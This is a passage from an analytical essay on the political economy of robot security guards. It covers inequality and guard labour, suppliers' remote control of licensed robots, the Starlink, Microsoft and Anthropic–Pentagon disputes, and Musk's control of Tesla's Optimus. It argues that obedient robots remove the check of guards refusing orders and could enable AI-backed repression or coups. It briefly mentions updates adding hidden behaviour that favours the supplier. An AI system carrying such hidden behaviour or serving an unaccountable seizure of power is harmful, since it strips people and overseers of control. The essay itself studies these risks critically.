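The outcome depends on how the oligarchs settle their differences. Saint-Paul finds that if one oligarch decides policy and makes something fairly high on the list, that oligarch will usually allow AI and pay for a basic income. If the state cannot collect enough tax, the same oligarch may prefer to block AI and keep the middle class employed. Saint-Paul calls this option "post-Fordism", a reference to Henry Ford's high wages.

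If the oligarchs instead bid for policies by offering politicians money, the policy that yields the largest total profit wins. The makers of necessities sell to everyone and can outbid the makers of luxuries, so AI goes ahead, there is no basic income, and industry mass-produces only the basics. But if public pressure makes a high tax inevitable, the makers of necessities would rather block AI than pay it. And if owners value staying in business for its own sake, those who would be driven out of business bid more and may stop AI.

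The model helps correct the idea that owners must eventually share their wealth because somebody has to buy their products. Some owners will want to share it, but they may lose the argument to others who don't need to. The model has gaps as a guide to security robots, however. It assumes that no newcomer can use AI to compete with an oligarch, although such barriers to competition are in dispute. It also leaves unskilled work and its wages intact, while security robots would replace unskilled work such as guarding a door.

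A robot licensor could sell mainly to governments, landlords and rich households, and would then lose little revenue if the middle class stopped shopping. Saint-Paul ignores what the oligarchs buy because they are so few, which is reasonable for bread or televisions but may not be for robots. A licensor with these customers would probably side with the makers of necessities against a basic income.

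### Does inequality create demand for guards?

A robot licensor might even gain from greater inequality, if more unequal societies hire more guards. The usual evidence comes from *Guard Labor*, by the economists Bowles and Jayadev (2004). Guard labour is work spent protecting property and enforcing order rather than producing goods and services. Bowles and Jayadev define it very broadly, counting police, private guards, prison staff and soldiers, but also workplace supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed, on the theory that fear of losing a job keeps workers in line.

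By this measure, guard labour grew from about 6 per cent of the American labour force in 1890 to about 26 per cent in 2002. Supervisors were by far the largest group in 2002, at nearly 16 per cent. Among guards, a group that includes police and prison officers, the share working for private employers rose from 28 per cent to 47 per cent over the same period. *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024) defines guard labour by occupation and finds that it rose from 19.5 per cent in 1950 to 29.4 per cent in 2017. It also finds more guard labour in areas with higher income inequality.

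Bowles and Jayadev also compared countries and found that the share of guard labour rose with income inequality. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That is extraordinarily high for social science, but the evidence is limited. Their graph shows only eight countries, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.98. They say that adding the other rich countries does not change the basic result. The international measure also excludes police and private guards, because they lacked figures for these outside the United States. The correlation mostly shows that unequal countries have a lot of managers, since it comes almost entirely from supervisors, whom they counted using an occupational category of legislators, senior officials and managers.

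Pacific Standard's *Security Guards Outnumber High School Teachers in the United States* reports a later, more relevant comparison by the same economists, covering "protective service workers" in 16 countries in 2000. The United States ranked first for both guards and inequality. The very unequal states of New York and Louisiana employed twice as many security workers, as a share of the labour force, as Idaho and New Hampshire. Even this count includes game wardens and parking attendants.

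Neither comparison shows that inequality causes guarding, and Bowles and Jayadev themselves describe their patterns as "sufficient to suggest questions, not answers". New York has more inequality than Idaho, but it also has more skyscrapers, tourists and subway stations. In *Estimating Guard Labor*, Jayadev found that guard labour is also higher where governments have less legitimacy and political conflict is greater, and either could drive both inequality and the hiring of guards. In *Inequality and guard labor, or prohibition and guard labor?*, Kufenko and Geloso (2017) suggest that the war on drugs also raised the need for supervision by damaging institutions and trust, though they present this as adding to the inequality explanation, not replacing it.

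If inequality raises the demand for guards, the robots' owners get richer, inequality grows, and frightened or resentful people ask for more protection, which makes the owners richer again. This loop makes the owners much richer only if something already keeps competitors out. In the earlier example, each extra post would bring a sole licensor $175,200 a year but a competing supplier $8,760, and a rush of new customers would attract new suppliers.

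The loop would also be weak if guarding were the owners' only business. Knightscope estimates that the whole physical security market is worth about $230 billion a year, which is less than 1 per cent of American output. A monopoly over all of it would make some people very rich but have little effect on the country's overall distribution of income. For the loop to matter, the same owners would have to earn large profits from AI in the rest of the economy, as they do in Carvalho's account.

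### Cheap competition

So far nobody seems to be collecting much economic rent from guard robots. Revenue from Knightscope's robots and emergency telephones barely covered their direct costs in early 2026. The case for concentrated profit is therefore a forecast, and the best argument against it is that both the software and the machines are becoming cheap.

Carvalho takes seriously the possibility that small organisations could run human-level AI on their own computers. The leading developers could then no longer threaten to cut anyone off, and every country could afford its own system. This looks more likely than when Carvalho wrote in January 2025, because by December 2026 the best downloadable models were only a few months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks.

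A lead of a few months isn't worth much in the guard business. If the sole licensor could charge $25 an hour for only three months before a rival caught up and the price fell, it would earn $43,800 above cost on each post. Few customers would have signed a contract by then. A newcomer that starts with a free model also avoids much of the development cost. If that cost fell from $2 billion to $200 million, a supplier charging $6 an hour would need about 4,600 posts to recover it, down from 46,000, and the market would have room for many more suppliers.

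However, general benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a model can steer a robot down a wet staircase, and the recordings needed to train it may belong to whoever already has a fleet. Carvalho adds that advanced AI could be cheap to train but still expensive to run, which matters for a robot that has to interpret video all day. Carvalho also suggests that governments might restrict open models because they fear terrorists and hostile states.

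Even in Carvalho's "no moat" case, the profit could move to the companies that build on cheap models. Most of the money from the internet boom went to platforms that ran on the network, like Google and Amazon, although investors had expected it to go to makers of network equipment, such as Cisco. Carvalho thinks an AI platform could grow even faster than those did, because it can add AI agents without hiring people. In the guard business, the platform might be the software that connects every robot, door and alarm in a city, regardless of who made the robots.

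Hardware is getting cheaper as well. In 2024 Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, began selling a humanoid robot, the G1, for about $16,000. Spread over three years of continuous use, that is 61 cents an hour, compared with $3.81 for a Boston Dynamics Spot, which starts at about $100,000. The G1 is not a guard. It weighs 35 kilograms, is as tall as an eight-year-old and runs for about two hours on a battery. But buying four to work in turns would cost only $2.44 an hour, so hardware prices don't rule out the assumed running cost of $5 an hour.

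Robot prices will probably fall further if production grows. Many cost forecasts assume that each doubling of total output reduces a product's cost by a fixed percentage. At an assumed 20 per cent, five doublings would bring a $16,000 robot down to about $5,200. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that change could be much faster, with AI systems doing research that compresses a century of technical progress into a decade and leads to explosive industrial growth. It predicts slower progress where research depends on slow or expensive experiments, and teaching a robot to restrain a struggling person without hurting anyone looks like one of those areas. Below a certain point, the price of the robot's body would hardly matter, because insurance, software and the people who respond to alarms would make up most of the bill.

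Unitree also shows that a company can make money selling cheap robots. In 2025 it earned a profit of 288 million renminbi on revenue of 1.7 billion renminbi (about $240 million), roughly twenty times Knightscope's revenue. But hardly any of its business is guarding. In the first three quarters of the year, research and education customers accounted for about 74 per cent of its humanoid revenue and industrial users for 9 per cent.

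American customers may not get the benefit, because of the import ban on foreign-made mobile robots. In June 2026 the Defense Department also put Unitree on its list of companies linked to the Chinese military. There are real security reasons to keep a foreign company's cameras out of courthouses and airports, but the restrictions have the same effect on price whatever the reason for them. Robot guards could cost close to $25 an hour in a protected market and close to $6 in an open one.

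Competition in an open market could take away most of the owners' economic rent and still put far more robots on the street. At $6 an hour, five robot posts would cost as much as one human guard post does now.

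## Who controls a robot that its user only licenses?

A shop that rents a guard robot for $6 an hour decides where and when it patrols, but the supplier can usually stop it from working. How much that matters depends on the contract, the robot's design, and how quickly the shop could find another guard.

Legal title is ownership that a court recognises, including the right to sell the robot or take it back. Day-to-day command is the power to give it orders. Separately, the supplier may keep some ability to change, limit or stop the robot remotely, even after selling it. In Dublin, Ohio, Knightscope had title to DubBot and ran its software, while the police had command. The Massachusetts State Police have both title to and command of their two Spots. But someone who buys a robot normally gets only a licence to its software, as with a phone, so buying the hardware doesn't end the manufacturer's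 involvement.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters mainly because contracts are incomplete. No contract can specify what a guard should do in every riot, flood and custody dispute. In their theory, the owner decides the cases that the contract leaves out. With a networked robot, the customer may have the legal right to decide, while the software lets the supplier do it instead. A court might eventually side with the customer, but the robot could stand idle for months before then.

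### The supplier's levers

Remote shutdown is the fastest way for a supplier to control a robot it has licensed out. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that someone had locked the machines remotely, so the thieves could not use them. Most people would applaud that, but a supplier could also shut down a courthouse's robots. A customer could ask for robots without remote shutdown, but a thief could then use a stolen one, which is too great a risk if the robot is armed. It might be better to require both the supplier and the customer to approve a shutdown.

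A robot that depends on the supplier's computers can also stop working without a shutdown command. If it sends its video to a data centre for interpretation, it becomes little more than a stationary camera when the connection fails or the supplier closes the account. The customer can insist on software that runs on the robot or on a computer in the building, though this costs more. The easiest way to check that it works is to disconnect it from the supplier's computers for a day before signing the contract.

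Software updates are the supplier's most flexible means of controlling the robot. An update can fix a fault in how the robot opens doors, but it can also change whom the robot lets through or how soon it issues a warning. It could even add hidden behavior that favors the supplier and that the customer's tests would probably miss. A careful customer tries each update on one robot first and negotiates the right to refuse it. Refusing works only for a while, because more and more people learn about the security holes in the old software.

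The supplier's terms of use define what the customer may do with the robot. The supplier can enforce them by ending the contract or by programming the robot not to perform forbidden tasks. A customer as large as an airport can negotiate a list of permitted uses that the supplier cannot change without the customer's consent, and a hearing before the supplier cuts off service.

The supplier may also hold the robot's recordings. It could train new software on them, pass them to the police, or make them hard to retrieve when the customer wants to switch suppliers. Customers can store the recordings themselves and demand them in a format that a competitor's system can read. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given users of connected products, including renters, a right to the data those products generate. Passers-by in the recordings also have privacy rights, but neither the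 supplier nor the customer has much reason to defend them.

A supplier can also exert power more slowly, by controlling spare parts and repairs. In Poland, several trains made by the company Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired the hacking group Dragon Sector, which said in 2023 that it had found code that locked trains after they had stood at competitors' workshops. Newag denied responsibility. Customers who license robots can stock parts and negotiate access to repair manuals, but the Polish case suggests that they also need permission to inspect the code and someone who can read it.

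Finally, the supplier can refuse to renew the contract when it ends, without having to accuse the customer of anything. The defences are much the same as against a sudden price rise, but the second supplier's contract should also end in a different year from the first's.

Keeping a few human guards makes an airport less dependent on the company that licenses its robots, but it is expensive when the robots are cheap. At the invented prices used earlier, an airport with forty posts would spend about $2.1 million a year to put robots on all of them at $6 an hour. Using people instead of robots at four of the posts, at $30 an hour, would add about $840,000, or 40 per cent. If a sole licensor charged $25 an hour for its robots, using people at those four posts would add only 2 per cent. The human guards therefore look like more of an extravagance when robots are cheap, and a finance director looking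 for savings would soon notice them.

Unlike an airport, a government can change the law, seize the machines or threaten the supplier's other business. Three recent disputes give some idea of how well a supplier's controls work against armed customers, including states, although they concern satellite internet, cloud storage and AI software, not guard robots.

### Starlink near Crimea

Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, steered over Starlink, toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. Starlink did not work near the Crimean coast, and the drones lost contact. Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes, to extend the coverage, and he refused. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally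 said that Musk had ordered his engineers to switch off existing coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this.

Musk wrote on X in September 2023 that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He has also said that American sanctions barred the company from serving Crimea without government approval. According to Isaacson, he feared that Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that the ships Musk had spared went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

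Musk got his way because no contract obliged SpaceX to cover Crimea and no other company could offer anything comparable. He may have been right about the danger. Even so, a businessman whom no Ukrainian or American had elected made a decision about the conduct of a war, and neither country had a ready way to overrule him. (Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones at the end of October anyway.)

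The American government later dealt with the problem by paying SpaceX. Isaacson describes how the company created Starshield, a military version of the service, and sold or licensed satellites and services to the US military and other agencies, which could then decide how to use them. This returned some control to public officials in the United States, but not in Ukraine.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

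In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said this was because Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

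Here the supplier used its terms to stop something that many people would call an abuse. Microsoft could do this because the services ran on its computers and a clear rule in its contract applied. But the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. A customer that can move its data in a week loses some time and money when a supplier cuts it off, but it keeps the data.

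Microsoft also learned of the problem from outside, when journalists supplied the evidence. Its employees had been protesting about its Israeli contracts for months. Smith said that the company had reviewed its business records but not the customer's content, because it respects customers' privacy. Such respect for privacy helps honest customers trust a supplier but also limits the supplier's ability to detect misuse by others. The Palestinians in the recordings had no contract with Microsoft and no formal way to complain to it.

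### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over terms of use between Anthropic and the US Defense Department ended up in two courts. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which the military and its contractors used. The company barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and according to Fortune (2026) it did so through both its contracts and safeguards in the model. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before.

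In its public statement, Anthropic said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. It offered to help make the technology more reliable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values. DW also quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Judging by their public statements, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who has the authority to forbid it.

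Hegseth responded in March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

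The appeals court applied a law that covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic said it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not rely on AI "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, any company that updates its robots' software and limits their use could qualify as a risk.

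Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, and thought the law did not apply to a contractor who openly enforces restrictions that the government dislikes. She also pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes suppliers will refuse to help with abuses, because the government can use the same power to remove both private vetoes that escape public control and those that protect the public.

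So far the Pentagon has won the narrower contest over what goes into its own systems, because the 2018 procurement law is broad and because it could choose other suppliers. Anthropic has kept its restrictions, at a cost it estimates at billions of dollars in lost business. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

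Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink, while the Israeli unit and the Pentagon could both switch to other suppliers. That difference seems to explain the outcomes better than the wording of any contract. A supplier of guard robots would therefore have little leverage over its users in a competitive market where they can switch quickly, but a great deal in the concentrated market that the scenario assumes.

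### Who controls the supplier?

In these disputes, "the supplier" sometimes meant a large organisation and sometimes one man. Company law largely determines which. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders, so they can be sued for wasting shareholders' money. They owe no similar duty to a passer-by whom the company's robot pushes over, and that person would have to rely on some other kind of law.

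In an ordinary company each share has one vote, so a person needs more than half of the shares to be certain of winning a shareholder vote. Many technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet, have two classes of shares, and the founders' shares have ten or more votes each. Suppose a founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 per cent, while owning a tenth of the company. At ten votes per share, a founder with slightly more than an eleventh of all the shares can outvote everybody else.

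Defenders say this lets founders pursue long projects without worrying about quarterly profits. A founder with a majority can also refuse to sell a dangerous product that other investors want to sell, though critics answer that nobody can then stop the founder from selling one.

SpaceX concentrates control more than most companies. Musk had 85.1 per cent of the votes, according to the company's filing before its stock market listing in June 2026 (investingLive, 2026). Some of those votes come with shares he has not yet earned. He could vote them immediately, but he can collect their value only if he meets targets that include a colony of a million people on Mars. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he holds nearly all of those shares. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of investors complained in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he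 can be fired only if he votes against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Reuters that such a provision is "not common", because removing a chief executive is usually up to the board, in an article carried by the Deccan Chronicle.

Shareholders could still sue, but SpaceX has limited that option as well. To Vima describes mandatory arbitration, strict rules on shareholder proposals and the use of Texas corporate law, which together leave investors few ways to challenge management. So when Musk refused to extend Starlink in 2022, probably nobody inside the company could have overruled him, and the listing has not changed that.

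### Musk and the "robot army"

Tesla, the car company that Musk also runs, has by contrast only one class of shares, and in October 2025 he held about 13 per cent of them. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and the board had proposed paying him up to $1 trillion in shares if he met a series of targets. On an earnings call on 22 October, Musk told investors he wanted the shares because he didn't "feel comfortable building a robot army here" if shareholders could then oust him on the advice of ISS and Glass Lewis. He called the two firms, which advise investment funds on how to vote, "corporate terrorists".

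Musk said he wanted "a strong influence" over the robots, but not control. As early as 2024, he had asked for about 25 per cent of the votes at Tesla, a level he described as influential but low enough for others to overturn him (Fore, 2025, *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*). He also said shareholders should still be able to fire him "if I go insane" (Bloomberg, 2025, *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan*).

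Musk's complaint about the advisory firms has some merit. Index funds own large parts of most big companies, and Musk said that many of them vote as ISS or Glass Lewis recommends. If so, two little-known firms could decide who runs a company that makes robots by the million. He may also have used "army" to mean only a very large number of machines, since he mostly describes Optimus as a worker.

Still, the worry makes sense only if Tesla keeps some control over the robots after customers get them. The head of a refrigerator company would not ask for a quarter of the votes to keep his influence over refrigerators it had sold, because the company no longer controls them. A company that can update and stop its robots keeps some control over them after delivery, and whoever controls the company has that power.

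*Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army*, a fiercely hostile article on the electric-vehicle site Electrek, gives the obvious reply that anyone who controls an army must be removable. It adds that democracies do not give a commander a quarter of the votes on their own dismissal. It also notes that Musk had previously justified his wish for control by the dangers of AI, but this time said nothing about safety. The comparison with a democracy is limited, however, because if Musk held no shares, other investors would control the robots, and the people whom the robots watch or restrain would still have no vote.

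The robots were a long way from an army. Electrek says that people remotely steered the Optimus robots at one of Tesla's big events and that an Optimus later failed to deliver popcorn. In another video, an Optimus performed kung fu. Musk said nobody was controlling it, but Electrek suspected that Tesla had scripted most of the moves. Musk said on the call that a dexterous hand, AI for the physical world and mass production would take "an immense amount of work". In January 2026 he told investors that Tesla was not yet using Optimus in its factories in any material way. His pay award includes a target of delivering a million robots, but by November 2026 he had met none of the award's targets. This evidence does not suggest that Optimus could do a guard's job today.

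### The pay award

Glass Lewis recommended that shareholders reject the award as "excessively dilutive", meaning the new shares would shrink other shareholders' stakes too much. Tesla's board argued that it needed to keep and motivate Musk, and told shareholders that the plan offered what he valued most, a meaningful vote. On 6 November 2025 shareholders approved the award with more than 75 per cent of the votes cast, according to preliminary figures in Grogan-Fenn's *Tesla Trillion* (2025).

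The award has twelve parts, each worth 1 per cent of the company's shares. To collect all of them, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion, more than six times its value at the time, and meet operational targets such as putting a million robotaxis on the road. He would then have about 29 per cent of the votes. That is more than the 25 per cent he had asked for, but the other shareholders could still outvote him if enough of them agreed.

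Courts have been a weaker check. A Tesla shareholder sued over an earlier pay award to Musk, from 2018, and a Delaware judge cancelled it. In December 2025 the state's supreme court agreed that the board had breached its duty to shareholders but restored the award and set only nominal damages, according to *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement in Response to Ruling* (2025), a statement by the shareholder's lawyers, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann. The shares from that award probably account for most of the rise in Musk's share of the votes at Tesla, which had reached about a fifth by December 2026.

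### The merger talks

A merger offered Musk a much quicker way to control Tesla. SpaceX bought xAI, his AI company, in February 2026. In October, he confirmed that the boards of SpaceX and Tesla had each formed a special committee to consider a merger of the two companies. Under the plan being discussed, Tesla's shareholders would have exchanged their shares for SpaceX shares. Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the plan would dilute everyone's holdings except Musk's.

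Barclays analysts estimated that if SpaceX and Tesla merged, Musk would own about 37 per cent of the combined company and have 56 per cent of its votes (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*). The merger would have given him this control without requiring him to meet any of the targets in his Tesla award. It would also have taken him well past the limit he set for himself, because other shareholders cannot dismiss someone who has 56 per cent of the votes.

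Tesla's shareholders would have had to approve the deal, and the rules made that difficult. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reports that approval required 1.98 billion votes in favour, more than half of all Tesla shares, so not voting would have had the same effect as voting no. Musk called the requirement "quite a high hurdle". If he could vote his own fifth of the shares in favour, he would still have needed another 30 per cent of the total, or three-eighths of everybody else's shares. If only 70 per cent of those other shares were voted, about 54 per cent of those votes would have had to be in favour.

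On 7 December 2026, before shareholders could vote on the merger, the companies announced that they had ended talks because the committees could not agree on terms, including the value of each business. Tesla's shares fell by more than 11 per cent that morning. Musk had publicly called the merger a good idea, but his conflict of interest kept him off both committees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*, sees the collapse as a sign that Musk has limited power over his public companies.

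That is partly right. Independent directors did not give the controlling shareholder of one company the deal he wanted, but they were arguing about money. The analyst Dan Ives thought the deal needed a price above $475 per Tesla share, and *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026) cites a view among investors and advisers that Tesla's shareholders would want a premium of about 20 per cent. Directors whose duty is to get shareholders a good price would have had little reason to block a generous offer just because it gave one person lasting control of the robots. The boards could restart talks if the two share prices move closer to what each side wants.

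## What check disappears when machines replace guards and soldiers?

Even a founder whom nobody can fire needs other people to carry out his orders. If he tells human guards to drive a crowd out of a square with clubs, some may refuse, go home or join the crowd. Writers since the sixteenth century have treated this risk of disobedience as one of the main limits on what powerful people can do, and a robot fleet would remove most of it.

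### Rulers and their guards

The French writer Étienne de la Boétie, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, an essay he probably wrote in 1552 or 1553, asked why millions of people obey a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. *The Politics of Obedience* (2008), a modern edition of the essay, summarizes his answer as that people let themselves be governed, and that a tyrant falls without being attacked when they withdraw their support. La Boétie wrote that this support comes from five or six close associates who share in the tyrant's profits, six hundred people who profit under them, and six thousand under those.

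David Hume argued in a 1741 essay, later collected in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, that even a despot depends on the opinion of his guards. He wrote that "force is always on the side of the governed", so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". He could ignore what most Egyptians thought as long as a few thousand armed men believed that obeying him was right or worth their while. Replacing those men with machines would have let him ignore their opinion as well.

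*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that military AI could let a small group rule humanity by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Writers on AI-enabled coups make the same argument about seizing a state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that a government cannot do too much harm to the people it recruits its forces from.

Guards can oppose an order without openly refusing it. They can arrive late, fire over people's heads, warn a relative in the crowd, or describe the order in court years later. Officers find most of this hard to prove and therefore hard to punish. A robot's log could replace the guard's testimony, but the supplier may hold that log.

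### Why elites have shared power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on the threat of revolt. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927. The rich could see that poorer voters would tax them, but *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich gave way because they feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister, said in a speech in 1831: "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity of revolution" (quoted in Acemoglu and Robinson, 2005, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*).

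The elite could have handed out money instead and kept its power. But people can threaten a revolution only now and then, for example during a war or a slump, and once the danger has passed the elite has no reason to go on paying. Suppose people value next year's income at a fraction *β* of this year's, and a serious threat of revolt arises in a fraction *q* of years. In the 2000 model, a promise to share income whenever the threat arises is worth

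1 − *β*(1 − *q*)

times as much to the poor as democracy, which would share income every year. With *β* at 0.9, people who can threaten revolt nine years in ten would value the promise at 91 per cent of democracy. If they can do it only one year in ten, the figure is 19 per cent, and they will probably hold out for the vote. This has the odd result that a well-organised opposition may get welfare payments and no vote, which Acemoglu and Robinson suggest may explain why Germany, with the strongest socialist party of its time, created a welfare state.

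Robots could therefore have two opposite effects in this model. If they made revolution hopeless, the elite would have no reason to offer people money or votes. But if they only made chances to revolt rarer, the elite's promises would be less believable, and people who had one chance in a generation might insist on lasting power.

The 2000 model leaves out the possibility that the elite could crush the revolt. The book includes it, with examples such as white South Africa and the Argentine military governments of the 1960s and 1970s. But Acemoglu and Robinson argue that repression kills people, destroys property and can bring sanctions, and that if it fails, the elite may get the revolution it was trying to avoid.

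*Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) sorts elites by how well they can repress. A tough elite can crush a revolt at no cost, a flexible one can do it at some cost, and a weak one can't do it at all. If everybody knows which kind they face, the tough elite concedes nothing, the flexible elite makes a limited concession, and the weak elite has to accept full democracy. The flexible elite concedes only because repression would cost it more, so if robots make repression cost less than the concession, it will behave like a tough one.

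In the model, the poor do not attempt a revolution against a tough elite, because they know they would lose. A robot force could therefore end the elite's need to compromise without ever attacking anyone, and petitions from the people living under it would stop working.

Some people explain democracy by causes other than the fear of revolt. The elite's values may have changed, rival factions within it may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have forced reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, but think the threat of revolution mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If they overestimate that threat's role, robots would remove less of what made elites share power.

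### The price of repression

An example with invented figures shows how the guards' reliability can determine whether an elite represses a revolt or makes a concession. The elite loses 20 if it ends the revolt with a concession. If it sends in guards, it loses 10, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they refuse and it loses another 80. The expected loss from repression is 10 + 0.20 × 80 = 26, so the elite concedes.

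Robots cost 5 to send in and have a 2 per cent chance of failing. The expected cost is 5 + 0.02 × 80 = 6.6, so the elite represses. Robots are cheaper and more obedient than the guards, and the last two rows of the table show the effect of each advantage separately.

| Force | Cost of sending it | Chance it fails | Expected cost | Elite's choice, if conceding costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human guards | 10 | 20% | 26 | Concede |
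| Robots | 5 | 2% | 6.6 | Repress |
| Robots as unreliable as guards | 5 | 20% | 21 | Concede |
| Robots as expensive as guards | 10 | 2% | 11.6 | Repress |

The machines' obedience changes the outcome here, and their lower cost alone would not have been enough. With human guards, the elite's choice flips when 10 + 80*p* = 20, so the threshold for *p*, the chance of refusal, is 12.5 per cent. The elite represses below that threshold and concedes above it. Guards can therefore protect the public even if they would probably obey. In the example, the elite concedes even though the guards would obey four times out of five.

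The calculation assumes that the elite knows the odds and cares only about the average outcome. Real rulers often overestimate or underestimate how likely their guards are to refuse. A nervous elite might concede even if the chance of refusal were much lower than 12.5 per cent, since losing 80 could mean losing everything.

### When the owners don't need workers either

People who cannot fight can still stop work, so obedient guards are not enough for an elite that still needs workers. Suppose the elite in the example depends on the rebels' labour, and crushing them costs another 15 in strikes and lost production. Repression with robots then costs 21.6, and the elite concedes after all.

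Carvalho argues that AI and robots would remove this second restraint as well. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened them and their factories. They also had a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because they needed healthy, skilled workers and, in wartime, soldiers. If machines do the work and the fighting, that reason disappears. Carvalho expects the new elite to dismantle public education, pensions and unemployment insurance, and sees no reason for it to pay for a universal basic income.

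At the extreme, Carvalho imagines rich families retreating into isolated "palace households". Today, a family that owns a car factory sells the cars and spends the money on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, paying tax at nearly every step. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots that would grow food and cotton on its land. It would then buy and sell very little, so the state would have almost nothing to tax. Even a feudal lord was more closely tied to other people, since he needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and custom gave him duties toward them.

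A family could not really supply itself, because its robots would need chips. Carvalho notes elsewhere that one company in Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, using equipment that only one Dutch company can build. A more believable version, which Carvalho mentions in a footnote, is a club of rich owners who trade only with one another, and who could include the chip makers.

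A company that licenses robots also differs from a palace household because it depends on its customers' fees. Its owner could collect those fees for twenty years and then withdraw into such a household, but Carvalho's argument about broken dependence would apply fully only after that.

### Companies that had armed men

Acemoglu and Robinson write about elites that control a state. Companies have also commanded armed forces, and three of them show how much private owners had to fear from their own guards.

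The East India Company, a British trading company, ruled most of India by the 1850s with more than 200,000 Indian soldiers, called sepoys, and far fewer Europeans. Apart from some local mutinies, the sepoys had fought its wars for a century. In 1857 a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle, which soldiers had to bite open, were greased with cow and pig fat, offending both Hindus and Muslims. The soldiers also had older complaints about pay, service overseas and the Company's seizure of Awadh, where many of their families lived. At Meerut, a court martial imprisoned 85 cavalrymen for refusing the cartridges. On 10 May their comrades freed them, killed British officers and marched on Delhi, and most of the Company's Bengal army soon mutinied or was disarmed.

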